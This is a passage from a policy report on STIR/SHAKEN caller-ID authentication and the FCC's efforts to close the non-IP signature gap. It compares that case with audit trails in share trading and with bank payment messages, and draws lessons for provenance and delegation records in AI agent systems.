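A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone (spoofing). STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for authenticating calls, lets the caller's phone company attach a digital signature and state how much it knows about the call. At the highest level, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the lowest, it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to warn about or block the call.

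The signature travels with the call over networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP), but many calls still cross older equipment that cannot carry it. According to the FCC (2025), the US telecoms regulator, the signature is lost if any part of the route uses non-IP technology. The call still goes through, so neither person notices. Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* calls these older networks a leading cause of unsigned calls.

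The US Congress required the technology in the TRACED Act of 2019. By May 2026, phone companies had been installing it for about five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). The FCC extended the requirement in 2022 to companies that bring foreign calls into the country, and in 2023 to other companies in the middle of a call's route.

*FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap* explains that the same law exempts companies that rely on older networks until a method for those networks has been developed and is reasonably available. An exempt company in the middle of a route can therefore remove the benefit of a signature that another company paid to add.

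In April 2025 the FCC proposed giving these companies two years to upgrade to IP or adopt a method that works with their existing equipment. One option sends the signature separately over the internet while the call crosses the old network. PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* adds that companies in the middle would have to pass on any such data unaltered, with exceptions for technical needs and security threats.

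Further FCC proposals in 2026 would ban phone companies from deliberately choosing routes that strip signatures, and would end the last two extensions for companies that had claimed hardship. Each company pays for its own equipment, and the extensions suggest that the cost was a burden for some.

A signature that arrives intact can show that a caller has the right to use a number, but scammers can have valid numbers too. Phone companies can also vouch for callers they have not properly checked, a practice the FCC wants to prohibit explicitly.

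### Who paid, and what became common

| | Share trading | Bank transfers | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing information** | Links between records, and the customer | The payer and payee | Proof of the caller's number |
| **Pressure for a repair** | SEC rule | Bank supervisors' guidance | Act of Congress and FCC rules |
| **Who pays** | Exchanges, FINRA and brokers | Banks | Phone companies |
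| **What became common** | A database and a way to link records | A message type | A signature format |
| **Time needed** | 14 years from the crash to full operation | 16 months from the supervisors' draft to launch | About two years from the law to early use, with the non-IP gap still open in 2026 |

These industries all started without moving everyone to one protocol. Brokers kept their own systems and reported to a shared database, while banks added a message to a network they already used. Phone companies agreed on a signature, but the signature works fully only where the companies also share the underlying technology. The FCC's 2025 proposal would let them close that gap by either moving to one protocol or carrying the same signature over different ones.

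Regulators applied pressure in all three cases, but this does not prove that voluntary repairs always fail, because an industry that fixed such a problem quietly would have left fewer public documents. Still, the pattern fits the companies' incentives, since trades, payments and calls were already going through without the missing information.

### What could carry over to agents

The daisy chain suggests that agents do not need a single identifier that stays with a record through every step. In the supplies order, `msg-41` connects the two companies' separate traces, and the Consolidated Audit Trail links records the same way on a huge scale. But the audit trail's operator also checks for mismatches every day, whereas the laboratory and the supplier might not discover a missing record until after a dispute began.

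Adding the originator to an A2A message would be closer to the banks' fix, and probably cheaper than a central database. The originator could appear under a pseudonym, as customers now do in the Consolidated Audit Trail. But the supplier would have to trust the laboratory to identify the originator correctly, as the New York bank trusts the Brussels bank.

Agent systems could face a problem like the phone companies' when a step uses older credentials, such as API keys, and so drops the delegation chain. A standard for agents could require every bridge to pass on records it cannot read, or to send them by another route. Any exemption for older systems would need an end date, because companies would otherwise have little reason to replace those systems.

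Enforcement would be harder with agents. Brokers, banks and phone companies are regulated businesses, so a regulator knows whom to inspect. Anyone can run an MCP server or an A2A agent, including people in countries where the regulator has no power.

Agents' messages are also less uniform than stock orders. An order for 900 shares means the same thing to every broker, but a request for "90 gloves" could mean 90 single gloves or 90 pairs. A common record would therefore be easiest to introduce for purchases and payments, where companies already use fixed fields for the item, unit, quantity and price.
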